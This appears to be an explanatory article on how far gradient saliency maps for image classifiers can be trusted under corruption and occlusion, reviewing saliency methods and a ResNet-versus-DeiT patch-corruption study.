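# How far gradient saliency maps can be trusted when large parts of an image are corrupted or hidden

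## Saliency maps, corrupted regions and three meanings of "reliable"

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its influence on a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the photograph. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in a network, and medical specialists may use them to decide how far to trust a diagnosis. Gradient saliency maps use the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels, which a computer calculates by working backwards through the network. The simplest map takes one backward pass, and others take up to a few hundred.

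Frost on the lens or camera motion can corrupt an image, and a parked van can hide half of a cyclist. Whether a saliency map for such an image can be read in the same way as one for a clean image depends largely on the size of the damaged area. It also depends on what one expects of the map, since researchers use the word "reliable" for properties that can conflict.

### From pixels to a class score

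For an image $x$, a classifier computes one real number $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. These numbers are the class scores, or logits. They have no fixed range, and the highest one decides the label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

An explanation has to state which of the two quantities it explains, because they can move separately. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and lamp are 5, 3 and 1. Softmax then gives the dog a probability of 0.87. If the cat's logit drops to 1, the dog's probability rises to 0.96, although the dog's own logit has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ran into this when they generated images to suit a given class: an optimiser can raise the probability simply by pushing down the other classes. They therefore worked with the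 logit, and their saliency maps use it too. The derivative of the probability has a further drawback. It equals

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

and the bracket shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches one, so the derivative all but vanishes on the images where the network is most confident.

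Anyone computing a saliency map must also choose the target class, the class whose score the map explains. The true class and the predicted class are usually the same on a clean image but may differ on a corrupted one. If a model labels a damaged photograph of a dog "lampshade", the map for "dog" and the map for "lampshade" are different maps. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". The second question is about the difference between two logits. The same paper finds no consensus in the field on what saliency maps are for.

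Two families of network matter here, and both commonly take an input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters over this grid, each computing a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it lies. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) between the filters replace negative values with zero, and there are often max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. In deeper layers, the grid is coarser and each cell depends on a larger part of the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes the last convolutional layers as the best compromise, because they respond to class-specific content such as parts of objects and still keep the positions that later, fully connected layers lose. ResNet,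 the CNN family that recurs most often in this field, stacks many convolutional layers.

These operations also shape the gradient. During backpropagation, a ReLU passes the derivative back only where its input was positive, and max pooling passes it only to the cell that held the largest value. A slight change in the image can switch a ReLU off or move the maximum to a neighbouring cell, which changes the path the derivative takes to the pixels.

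*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which first cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. With $H = W = 224$ and $P = 16$, this gives 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. The network flattens each patch into 768 numbers, maps them linearly to a vector, and adds a learned position embedding to record the patch's place in the image. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Layers of self-attention then alternate with small networks that process each vector separately. In self-attention, every vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights set by a softmax over pairwise comparisons. The classifier uses only the final class token.

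The effect of a damaged spot therefore spreads differently in the two designs. Convolutional layers are local, so in a CNN the damage first affects only neighbouring positions. In a ViT, any patch can take in information from any other in the first layer, and the model learns during training which patches matter. Patches of 16 pixels are still used. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) evaluates maps on a ViT with the same 14 by 14 grid, and masks whole patches instead of pixels because its attribution methods work at patch level.

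### Five maps made from gradients

The **vanilla gradient** is the plain derivative of the target logit, without its sign:

$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel. To get one number per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the derivatives for the three colours, while some later work adds them up. They justify the map by starting with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A linear function also approximates a deep network close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. The map therefore shows which pixels need to change least to change the score most.

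That is a local quantity, and it differs from a pixel's contribution to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments and a model of the capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if an investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars come from the first. In the same model, the second investment has the larger derivative but makes the smaller contribution.

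**Gradient times input** moves towards the investor's question:

$$R_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by a pixel's value estimates how much that value adds to the score compared with a value of zero. The estimate is exact if the model is linear. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value zero can never appear on the map. If zero encodes black, a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background gets a map without the ball. Which colour disappears depends on the preprocessing. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, trained their network on zero-centred data, in which zero stands for an average colour rather than black.

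Both maps also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, and so is the derivative times the input, although the move from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, adds up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for "nothing there", to the actual image:

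$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients measures how much each pixel contributes to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. In the example, the derivative equals 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the difference in score. In general, the values over all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and if the values do not add up to the difference in score, the steps are too coarse. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline, though they acknowledge that an image of pure noise also conveys an absence of objects. The map depends on the chosen baseline as well as on the image.

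**SmoothGrad** deals with a different weakness. Smilkov and colleagues moved from one image to a copy with so little added noise that a person could not tell the two apart, and recorded the derivative at a single pixel along the way. It fluctuated strongly, while the network classified every intermediate image correctly. They concluded that an average over the neighbourhood is more informative than the value at one point, and approximated it with $n$ noisy copies:

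$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The averaged map measures the average sensitivity of the score across slightly noisy copies of the picture. Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged these settings by eye, using maps of clean photographs. They did not claim that the speckle in a raw map is always an artefact. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide their importance.

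**Grad-CAM** stops short of the pixels. It takes the grids of activations $A^k$ (feature maps) in a late convolutional layer, averages the derivative of the logit over all $Z$ positions in each grid to obtain a weight, and combines the grids:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

A Grad-CAM map shows roughly which regions contain features that the network treats as evidence for the target class. The final ReLU discards evidence against it. For VGG, an older CNN, the map has 14 by 14 cells, which the user enlarges to the size of the photograph, so its smooth outlines come from interpolation. Grad-CAM needs convolutional feature maps, so it has to be adapted to work on a ViT, which limits its use for comparing CNNs and ViTs.

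A saliency map's appearance depends on display choices as well as the formula. Smilkov and colleagues cap extreme values at the 99th percentile, because a handful of very large derivatives can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. They got clearer maps for natural photographs by taking absolute values, but Ancona and colleagues object that this merges evidence for a class with evidence against it. Two maps from the same derivative can therefore look very different, so a comparison needs identical display settings.

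### Kinds and amounts of damage

Natural corruption is damage of a kind that occurs without an adversary. The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a data set with 1,000 classes. It contains 15 types of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often a classifier $f$ still finds the true label $y$ on average over corruptions $\kappa$:

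$$\mathbb{E}_{\kappa}\big[\Pr(f(\kappa(x)) = y)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is instead the worst-case probability of a correct prediction, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} \Pr(f(x+\delta)=y)$, when an opponent chooses the most harmful change $\delta$ within a budget $b$. Good average performance is weak evidence of good worst-case performance.

Occlusion means that something covers part of an object or image. In daily life it is another object, and in experiments it is often a flat colour. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus turned occlusion into a method of explanation by covering portions of the input one after another and recording how the classifier's output changed. Ancona and colleagues repeated the procedure with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares gave maps that concentrated on the main subject. Unlike mild blur or noise,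 occlusion removes the covered content entirely and puts new edges and colours in its place. This difference is smaller when the corruption is severe. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C, leaves out the highest severity because it often obscures the object.

An adversarial patch is a small region that an attacker has optimised to mislead a classifier. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presents patches that an attacker can print and place anywhere in a scene. When a sticker made for the class "toaster" was on a table, the network classified the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. Such a patch occludes whatever it covers, but the harm comes from the content it adds.

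Severity and corrupted fraction are separate quantities. Severity is the strength of the damage where it occurs, whereas the corrupted fraction is the share of the image area that it affects. In ImageNet-C the corruption applies to the whole image, so the fraction stays at 100% while severity varies. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, who compared ResNets with the transformer DeiT, did the reverse and applied the highest severity to a varying number of randomly chosen patches. With 196 patches in an image, the conversion is simple division:

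| Corrupted patches | Corrupted fraction |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 32 | 16% |
| 96 | 49% |
| 160 | 82% |
| 196 | 100% |

The phrase "heavily corrupted" can thus refer to a thin fog over the whole image or to a black bar across a tenth of it, and results on one need not hold for the other. The description also has to include where the damage falls, which the two numbers don't capture. Four scattered patches can cover the same 2% of the image as one solid square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the square may hide an entire face.

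### Faithful, stable, meaningful

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language models, distinguishes this from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The usual test for images is to delete regions in order of saliency and track the model's score. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly when the most salient regions go first and slowly when they go last. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a heatmap may convincingly highlight a lesion even though changing that region barely affects the prediction, and that test results can depend on how the regions are altered. Sundararajan and colleagues had already given one reason: an image with deleted pixels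 can look unlike anything in the training data, which may be enough to lower the score. An image that is already half noise has this problem before the test begins.

"Reliable" can also mean stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) requires explanations to remain consistent under small perturbations, and the size of the perturbation matters. If noise too faint to see rearranges a map without changing the prediction, the map is a poor guide. But if the noise covers half the image, the model may well rely on different evidence, and then the map should change. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on the explanation method as well as the network, so results from a single kind of map are not enough to conclude that one network's explanations are more stable than another's.

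Finally, a map can be meaningful to a person, marking the things a person would point to. Researchers often measure this as localisation, the overlap between the map and an outline that people have drawn around the object. This measure assumes that the network should use only the object. In one photograph of a cabbage butterfly from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients also marked the leaf, which may really have contributed to the prediction. Ancona and colleagues see a bias here, because people favour the method whose maps match their expectations over methods that may be closer to the network's behaviour. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review that lists twelve properties of a good explanation, calls faithfulness to the network "correctness" and agreement with people's expectations "coherence", and recommends evaluating them separately.

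The three demands conflict in the toaster sticker example. The network's answer depends on the sticker, so a faithful map for "toaster" has to highlight it. That map will differ sharply from the one for the same table without the sticker, so it counts as unstable. It will also puzzle anyone who expects to see a toaster's outline. A map that stayed on the other objects would look more stable and more sensible, but it would hide the cause of the error. Gu and colleagues observed something similar with small adversarial patches. Part of DeiT's gradient map moved to the patch, while ResNet's map hardly changed. ResNet's map is more stable, but such patches can fool ResNet too, and when they do, a map that shows no trace of the patch is hard to call faithful.

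It is just as common for a network to ignore a corrupted region, such as a smudge on the lens, and a faithful map then leaves that region dark. A faithful map should therefore highlight an occluder only if the network uses it. You can't tell whether it does from the heatmap alone, so you need a separate experiment, such as removing the sticker and recomputing the toaster score.

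## The comparison of ResNet and DeiT that raised the problem

The doubt about gradient maps on heavily corrupted images comes from a few sentences in a study by Gu and colleagues, first released in 2021 and published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. Gu and colleagues asked whether a ViT or a CNN is more robust when only some patches of an image are damaged, and they turned to saliency maps to find out why the two differ. They used gradient maps for adversarial patches but gave up on using them for natural corruption.

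### Matched networks and their fooling rates

ResNets and ViTs usually differ in training recipe as well as architecture, and the recipe alone can greatly change robustness. The study's supplement, under the slightly different title *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, shows this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. Adding two normalisation techniques to the training barely changed clean accuracy (93.4% without them, 93.8% with both) but raised the success rate of an attack with one adversarial patch from 35.9% to 71.1%.

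Gu and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with identical settings and paired them by size and accuracy. DeiT is a ViT designed to learn from ImageNet without a larger dataset. DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 79.9%, against 25 million and 78.8% for ResNet50. The smaller pair is less closely matched. DeiT-tiny has 5 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 72.2%, against 12 million and 69.4% for ResNet18.

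For the test of natural corruption they took 10,000 ImageNet photographs that both networks classify correctly. They damaged randomly chosen patches with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity and recorded the fooling rate, the share of these photographs that a network then gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{\text{photographs misclassified after corruption}}{\text{photographs both networks classified correctly before}}$$

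Both networks start with no errors on these photographs, so a difference in clean accuracy can't produce a difference in fooling rate directly. The results for the larger pair, averaged over the corruption types, were as follows:

| Corrupted patches | Corrupted fraction | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 | 49% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 | 82% | 43.4% | 22.1% |
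| 196 | 100% | 49.8% | 38.9% |

With 10,000 photographs, the sampling error of each rate is at most about half a percentage point, too small to explain the gaps. This does not include any variation from training the same networks again. DeiT-small makes at most half as many errors as ResNet50 when some patches remain clean or nearly clean, but 78% as many when the corruption covers the whole image. This pattern is consistent with a network that uses the clean patches and ignores the others, but the fooling rates alone do not establish that DeiT-small works this way.

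According to the supplement, DeiT has a lower fooling rate than ResNet across the corruption types and at each of the five severities. Its rate is still lower when the corrupted squares are larger than one input patch.

A corrupted patch in this experiment can still contain image content. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, illustrate this with one photograph and RVT-Ti, a small transformer built for robustness. When they corrupted 10% of the patches at the highest ImageNet-C severity, the network's confidence in the true class fell by only 2.5%. When they replaced the same patches with random noise, it fell from 63.8% to 17.3%. They attribute the difference to the plentiful information left in a corrupted patch, which the network can relate to neighbouring patches. One photograph is weak evidence for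 the size of the effect, but it is a good reason not to treat the table above as a measure of occlusion.

The corrupted squares also line up with DeiT's input patches, so a square of 32 by 32 pixels covers exactly four patches and leaves the rest untouched. A smudge on a real lens need not line up with them, and a misaligned square of the same size can touch nine. It is not known whether DeiT's lead would shrink in that case.

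### What the gradient showed for adversarial patches

The ranking reversed when patches were adversarial. A single such patch fooled DeiT more often than ResNet, and both networks failed almost every time once more than four patches (about 2% of the image) were adversarial. Explaining the reversal required a map that could be computed for both architectures. Many saliency methods were designed for CNNs, and it was unclear how well they would work on transformers. Gu and colleagues used the vanilla gradient, which requires only a differentiable network. They took the derivative of the predicted class's score, summed the absolute values over the three colour channels, and displayed the result in greyscale.

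DeiT's map visibly shifted towards the patch and ResNet's did not, and Gu and colleagues put numbers on this impression with two scores. For a map $M$ and a patch that covers the set of pixels $B$, the SUM score is the patch's share of the whole gradient:

$$\mathrm{SUM}(B) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} M_i}{\sum_{i} M_i}$$

The MAX score is the percentage of cases in which the map's largest value lies inside the patch. They computed both scores for the true class and the class the network wrongly predicted.

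A SUM score means little unless we compare it with the area of the patch. The shares of the 196 patches in any map add up to 100%, so the average share per patch is 1/196, or 0.51%, however unevenly the gradient is spread. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, the average is about 2.04%. The table compares the measured scores with these averages.

| SUM score | 16-pixel patch, true class | 16-pixel patch, wrong class | 32-pixel patch, true class | 32-pixel patch, wrong class |
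|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the area | 0.51% | 0.51% | 2.04% | 2.04% |
| ResNet50 | 0.42% | 0.55% | 1.40% | 2.08% |
| DeiT-small | 1.98% | 2.21% | 5.33% | 6.31% |
| ResNet18 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.74% | 1.31% |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04% | 1.33% | 3.97% | 4.97% |

When the map explains the true class on DeiT-small, a 16-pixel adversarial patch's share of the gradient is almost four times its share of the image area. On ResNet50, its share of the gradient is slightly less than its share of the area. The MAX scores for the same maps differ more, at 8.3% for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet50. The gradient on DeiT therefore does concentrate on the patch, and the comparison with area makes this finding stronger than the percentages alone suggest.

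This is still only a tendency across many images. About 98% of DeiT-small's gradient lies outside the patch, and the brightest point is also outside it in more than nine cases out of ten. Someone who used a single map to check whether a patch had caused an error would often look in the wrong place.

ResNet50's figures for the wrong class cast the most doubt on gradient maps, because they almost exactly match the patch's share of the image area (0.55% against 0.51%, and 2.08% against 2.04%). By this measure, the patch that caused the error is no more important than an average part of the photograph. One possible reason is the levelling-off described in the previous section, which can leave a decisive region with a small gradient. Low scores on ResNet are therefore poor evidence that the network makes little use of the patch.

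For DeiT there is evidence of another kind. Gu and colleagues traced its weakness to self-attention, where one patch can take nearly all the weight, and they tested this by changing the network. They divided the comparison values $Z_{ij}$ between patches by a temperature $T$ greater than one before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

A higher temperature makes the weights more even, so a single patch has less influence on the mixture. The fooling rate fell and clean accuracy hardly changed. This result supports their account better than any heatmap does, because it shows how altering the suspected cause affects the predictions.

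### Why they gave up gradients for natural corruption

For natural corruption, Gu and colleagues gave the opposite explanation, that DeiT ignores the damaged patches. They decided that gradients were of no use here. When only a few patches are corrupted, both networks still classify the image correctly, and the vanilla gradient is too noisy to reflect the slight changes. When a large area is corrupted, they write, the gradient is "very noisy and semantically not meaningful". They instead used attention rollout for DeiT and averaged feature maps for ResNet, and concluded that DeiT attends less to corrupted patches on the main object, while ResNet treats them as normal patches.

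The study includes no gradient map of a naturally corrupted image to support its remark about large areas. Its gradient figures, including four pages of maps in the supplement, all show adversarial patches, and its SUM and MAX scores also cover only adversarial patches. The supplement's examples of natural corruption are all rollout maps or feature maps, and they use patches of 16 or 32 pixels. A single 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the image. The remark deserves some weight because it reports what experienced researchers saw, but readers have nothing to check it against.

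It is also unclear exactly what the remark means. It gives no number for "large" and does not distinguish between the two architectures. "Noisy" presumably means noisier than on a clean image, but vanilla gradients are noisy there too. The first author's thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (Gu, 2022), describes the pattern in such maps generally as "barely recognizable". If the map for a clean photograph is already barely recognisable, the corruption may have added little noise.

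Another difficulty is that "semantically not meaningful" describes how a map looks to a person. A network that has lost most of an object may rely on scattered remnants of texture, and a faithful map would then look like scattered dots. The maps also depend on which class they explain. With 160 corrupted patches, ResNet50 misclassifies 43.4% of the photographs and DeiT-small 22.1%. If the maps explain the predicted class, as they did for the adversarial patches, then many of them explain a wrong label and need not trace the object. ResNet50 would have about twice as many of these maps as DeiT-small, and that alone could make ResNet50's gradients look worse.

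The argument about small areas is more convincing for a single map than for an average over many. Gu and colleagues could separate 1.98% from 0.42% by averaging the same noisy gradients, and their reasoning does not rule out the same calculation for naturally corrupted patches. If DeiT disregards such a patch, the patch's share of the gradient might fall below 0.51%, its share of the image area. The effect could be smaller than for adversarial patches, and detecting it could take more images, but noise alone does not make that impossible.

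Regardless of noise, the SUM score can barely detect that a network focuses on a large corrupted region. A single patch out of 196 can in principle have a share of the gradient up to 196 times its share of the area. A corrupted region of 160 patches covers 82% of the image, so its share of the gradient can be at most 1.2 times its share of the area. When the whole image is corrupted, the score is 100% for every network. The score could still detect that a network ignores a large corrupted region, since the region's share of the gradient can drop towards zero. A study of large areas would have to compare entire maps, or parts of the corrupted region with one another.

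### What a test of the remark would need

None of the requirements is exotic, and the networks and corruptions are already there. A convincing test would need at least the following:

- The same photographs at several corrupted fractions, starting from zero, with the severity held constant. The damage should lie in scattered patches in one version and in a single block in another.
- The noise floor for each network, that is, how much two of its maps differ when nothing that should matter has changed.
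- One fixed target class per photograph, with separate results for the images that the network still classifies correctly.
- Separate measures of how noisy a map is, how well it matches the outline of the object, and how faithful it is to the network.
- Separate results for each corruption type, since blur and noise destroy different information, and several training runs of each network.
- SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the same images. If they give usable maps where the vanilla gradient does not, the fault lies with the plain derivative and not with gradient methods as a whole.

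### Whether later work has tested it

Later research has drawn more on the study's robustness results than on its remark about gradients. For example, *Evaluating Model Robustness to Patch Perturbations*, a 2022 workshop submission by Gu, Tresp and Qin, proposes damaging individual patches as a general way to evaluate models.

Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they examined what happens inside a transformer when patches are damaged. They replaced 10% of the patches with noise and compared the attention weights before and after by their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two patterns are proportional. The similarity was only 0.43 in one example with RVT-Ti, and they report such shifts across ImageNet. This seems to conflict with the idea that transformers ignore damaged patches, although replacing a patch with random noise is harsher than the corruptions that Gu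 and colleagues used. The result doesn't test the remark about gradients, because attention weights and derivatives are different quantities.

Comparisons of gradient maps across architectures have since become more thorough. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods, including the vanilla gradient, on eight networks and finds that rankings established on CNNs do not reliably carry over to transformers. It also points out that transformers which restrict attention to local windows can leave traces of those windows in a gradient map. These traces come from the architecture and would appear on a clean image too, so each network's map of a corrupted image has to be compared with its own map of the clean image. The paper's robustness score, Max-Sensitivity, concerns small changes to the input and does not address an image that is half corrupted.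 There still appears to be no direct test of the remark about large areas, or even a documented repetition of the observation.

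## Small corrupted areas: telling a real change from noise

Corrupting four of an image's 196 patches rarely changes the prediction, and we must distinguish its effect on the gradient map from noise already in the clean image's map. Gu and colleagues went no further. Averaging over many images may still reveal the effect, but only if we know how large the noise is.

"Noise" can mean speckle within a single map, where neighbouring pixels get very different scores, or differences between the maps of two images that look the same. Speckle that stays the same from image to image does little harm, because it cancels out when we subtract one map from another. The second kind of noise remains after subtraction and hides small effects.

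### Why maps of clean images are noisy

Networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling compute piecewise linear functions, so the gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the borders between pieces. For example, the score $S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is 0.99 at both $x = 0.99$ and $x = 1.01$, but its derivative is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that jumps of this kind cause the speckle in saliency maps, but said this needed more evidence.

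Gradients at different inputs become less alike as a network gets deeper. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took networks with random weights, 200 ReLUs per layer and a single number as input, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise. They also proved that in a plain network with $L$ layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$. In a residual network, where each block adds its output to its input, the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$ if batch normalisation is used to rescale the activations. For 24 layers, $1/2^L$ is about 0.00000006 and $1/\sqrt{L}$ is about 0.2.

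We cannot use these numbers to predict what happens in a trained classifier. The proof covers fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. The proof also assumes that two inputs activate the same neurons only as often as expected by chance, but a photograph and its slightly damaged copy probably activate mostly the same ones.

Where the score has levelled off (saturation), the object's derivatives are small, and irrelevant pixels stand out more.

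Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, propose a further cause of noise. A ReLU blocks only negative values, so a background feature with a positive value passes through even if it is irrelevant to the class, and the gradient passes back along the same route. To test whether a map can highlight irrelevant pixels, they replaced the upper left corner of every 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The trained network's accuracy did not change significantly, but its gradient maps were not zero inside the patch.

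Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, but their result can be read another way. They describe using the same random patch in all images, so the network never saw the corner vary and never had to learn to ignore changes there. The gradient measures how the network's output would change if those pixels changed, so it may be large and correct even if the patch doesn't help tell the classes apart. On either reading, a nonzero gradient in a corrupted patch does not show that the patch matters to the decision. The right reference value is the gradient in the same place on the clean image, not zero.

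Kim and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Gradient, changes the backward pass so that the derivative $R$ passes through a unit with activation $a$ only if $a \cdot R$ exceeds a threshold, usually set at the 98th percentile of each layer. This stops weak background gradients from growing as they pass back through the layers. In the random-patch test, variants of Rectified Gradient and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input, put the least attribution inside the patch. Kim and colleagues also deleted the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, retrained the network and plotted its accuracy at several deletion levels. A lower area under this curve is better. The vanilla gradient scored 0.5568, no better than a random order of pixels at 0.5562, and Rectified Gradient scored 0.5385. However, Rectified Gradient is less suitable for detecting a small effect, because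 such a high threshold can remove a weak signal along with the noise.

The layers that reduce resolution leave a regular pattern. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, demonstrate it with an image of ones and a convolution with the kernel

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The convolution moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. If the score is the sum of the outputs, three pixels in every block of four have a gradient of 1 and the fourth has −1, although all pixels are identical. Taking absolute values would remove the pattern in this example, but not in general. With a 3 by 3 kernel of ones and the same stride, some pixels belong to one window and others to two or four, so their gradients differ by up to a factor of four.

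*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the fine-grained variation in ResNet50's gradient to max pooling and finds a similar trend in an untrained network. The paper treats this variation as an artefact because removing it hardly worsened how well the gradient predicted the score locally. Filtering it out helped less on a ViT, which suggests that transformers have other sources of noise.

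When Herdt and colleagues replaced the strided layers with smoother ones, the maps in hidden layers became cleaner and accuracy hardly changed, but the deletion score became 11.8% worse on average for the ImageNet networks. They suggest that the original network may really rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also treats speckle as a possible structural property of the network rather than noise. Whether speckle is noise matters less for detecting small effects, because a pattern with a period of two pixels repeats eight times across a 16-pixel patch and largely averages out when we add up the patch's scores.

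### How a damaged patch changes the rest of the map

If the score is a smooth function, a first-order approximation gives the change in its gradient after a small change $\delta$ in the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, write it as

$$\nabla S_c(x+\delta) - \nabla S_c(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

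Entry $H_{ij}$ of the Hessian $H$ is the rate at which the derivative at pixel $i$ changes with the value of pixel $j$. If the corruption affects only a set of pixels $B$, the derivative at pixel $i$ changes by about $\sum_{j \in B} H_{ij}\delta_j$, even if pixel $i$ is well outside $B$. Damage to 2% of the image can therefore change the map at any pixel that the network combines with the damaged ones. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map is the same for every image.

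The effect of a small change to the image depends on its direction as well as its size. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a score $S = g(w^\top x)$ with a curved function $g$, where changing the input by $\delta$ produces a relative change in the gradient of $w^\top\delta \cdot g''/g'$. Suppose the 150,528 weights all have the same size and $w$ has length 1. Changing every input value by $\epsilon$ with random signs typically moves $w^\top\delta$ by about $\epsilon$, but matching every sign to its weight moves it by $388\,\epsilon$ (388 is the square root of 150,528). An opponent who searches for a harmful change can therefore do far more damage than random noise of the same strength. In this simple model the relative change is equal at all pixels, so a normalised heatmap would look the same. In networks with several hidden units, the pattern can change too.

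The approximation fails in two situations that are common here. One is a large $\delta$. A small corrupted area does not make $\delta$ small, because at the highest severity the pixels inside the area may change drastically. For a smooth score, the exact change is then an integral along the path from the clean to the corrupted image:

$$\nabla S_c(x+\delta) - \nabla S_c(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt$$

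The other situation is a ReLU network. Its logit is linear within each piece, so the Hessian is zero there and undefined at the borders. The formula therefore predicts no change, while the real gradient stays constant until the image crosses a border and then jumps. Ghorbani and colleagues had to replace the ReLUs with a smooth substitute to compute their attacks, though the resulting images also worked against the original network. Transformers usually have smooth activation functions, so their Hessian exists, but $\delta$ still has to be small for the formula to be accurate.

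### Fragile maps and calmer networks

Saliency maps can change greatly even when the image shows no visible change. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8, about 3% of the range from 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The maps did keep some information, since two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would overlap by only about 2%. They also note that the noise changed local pockets of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. This favours measuring saliency summed over whole patches rather than tracking single pixels.

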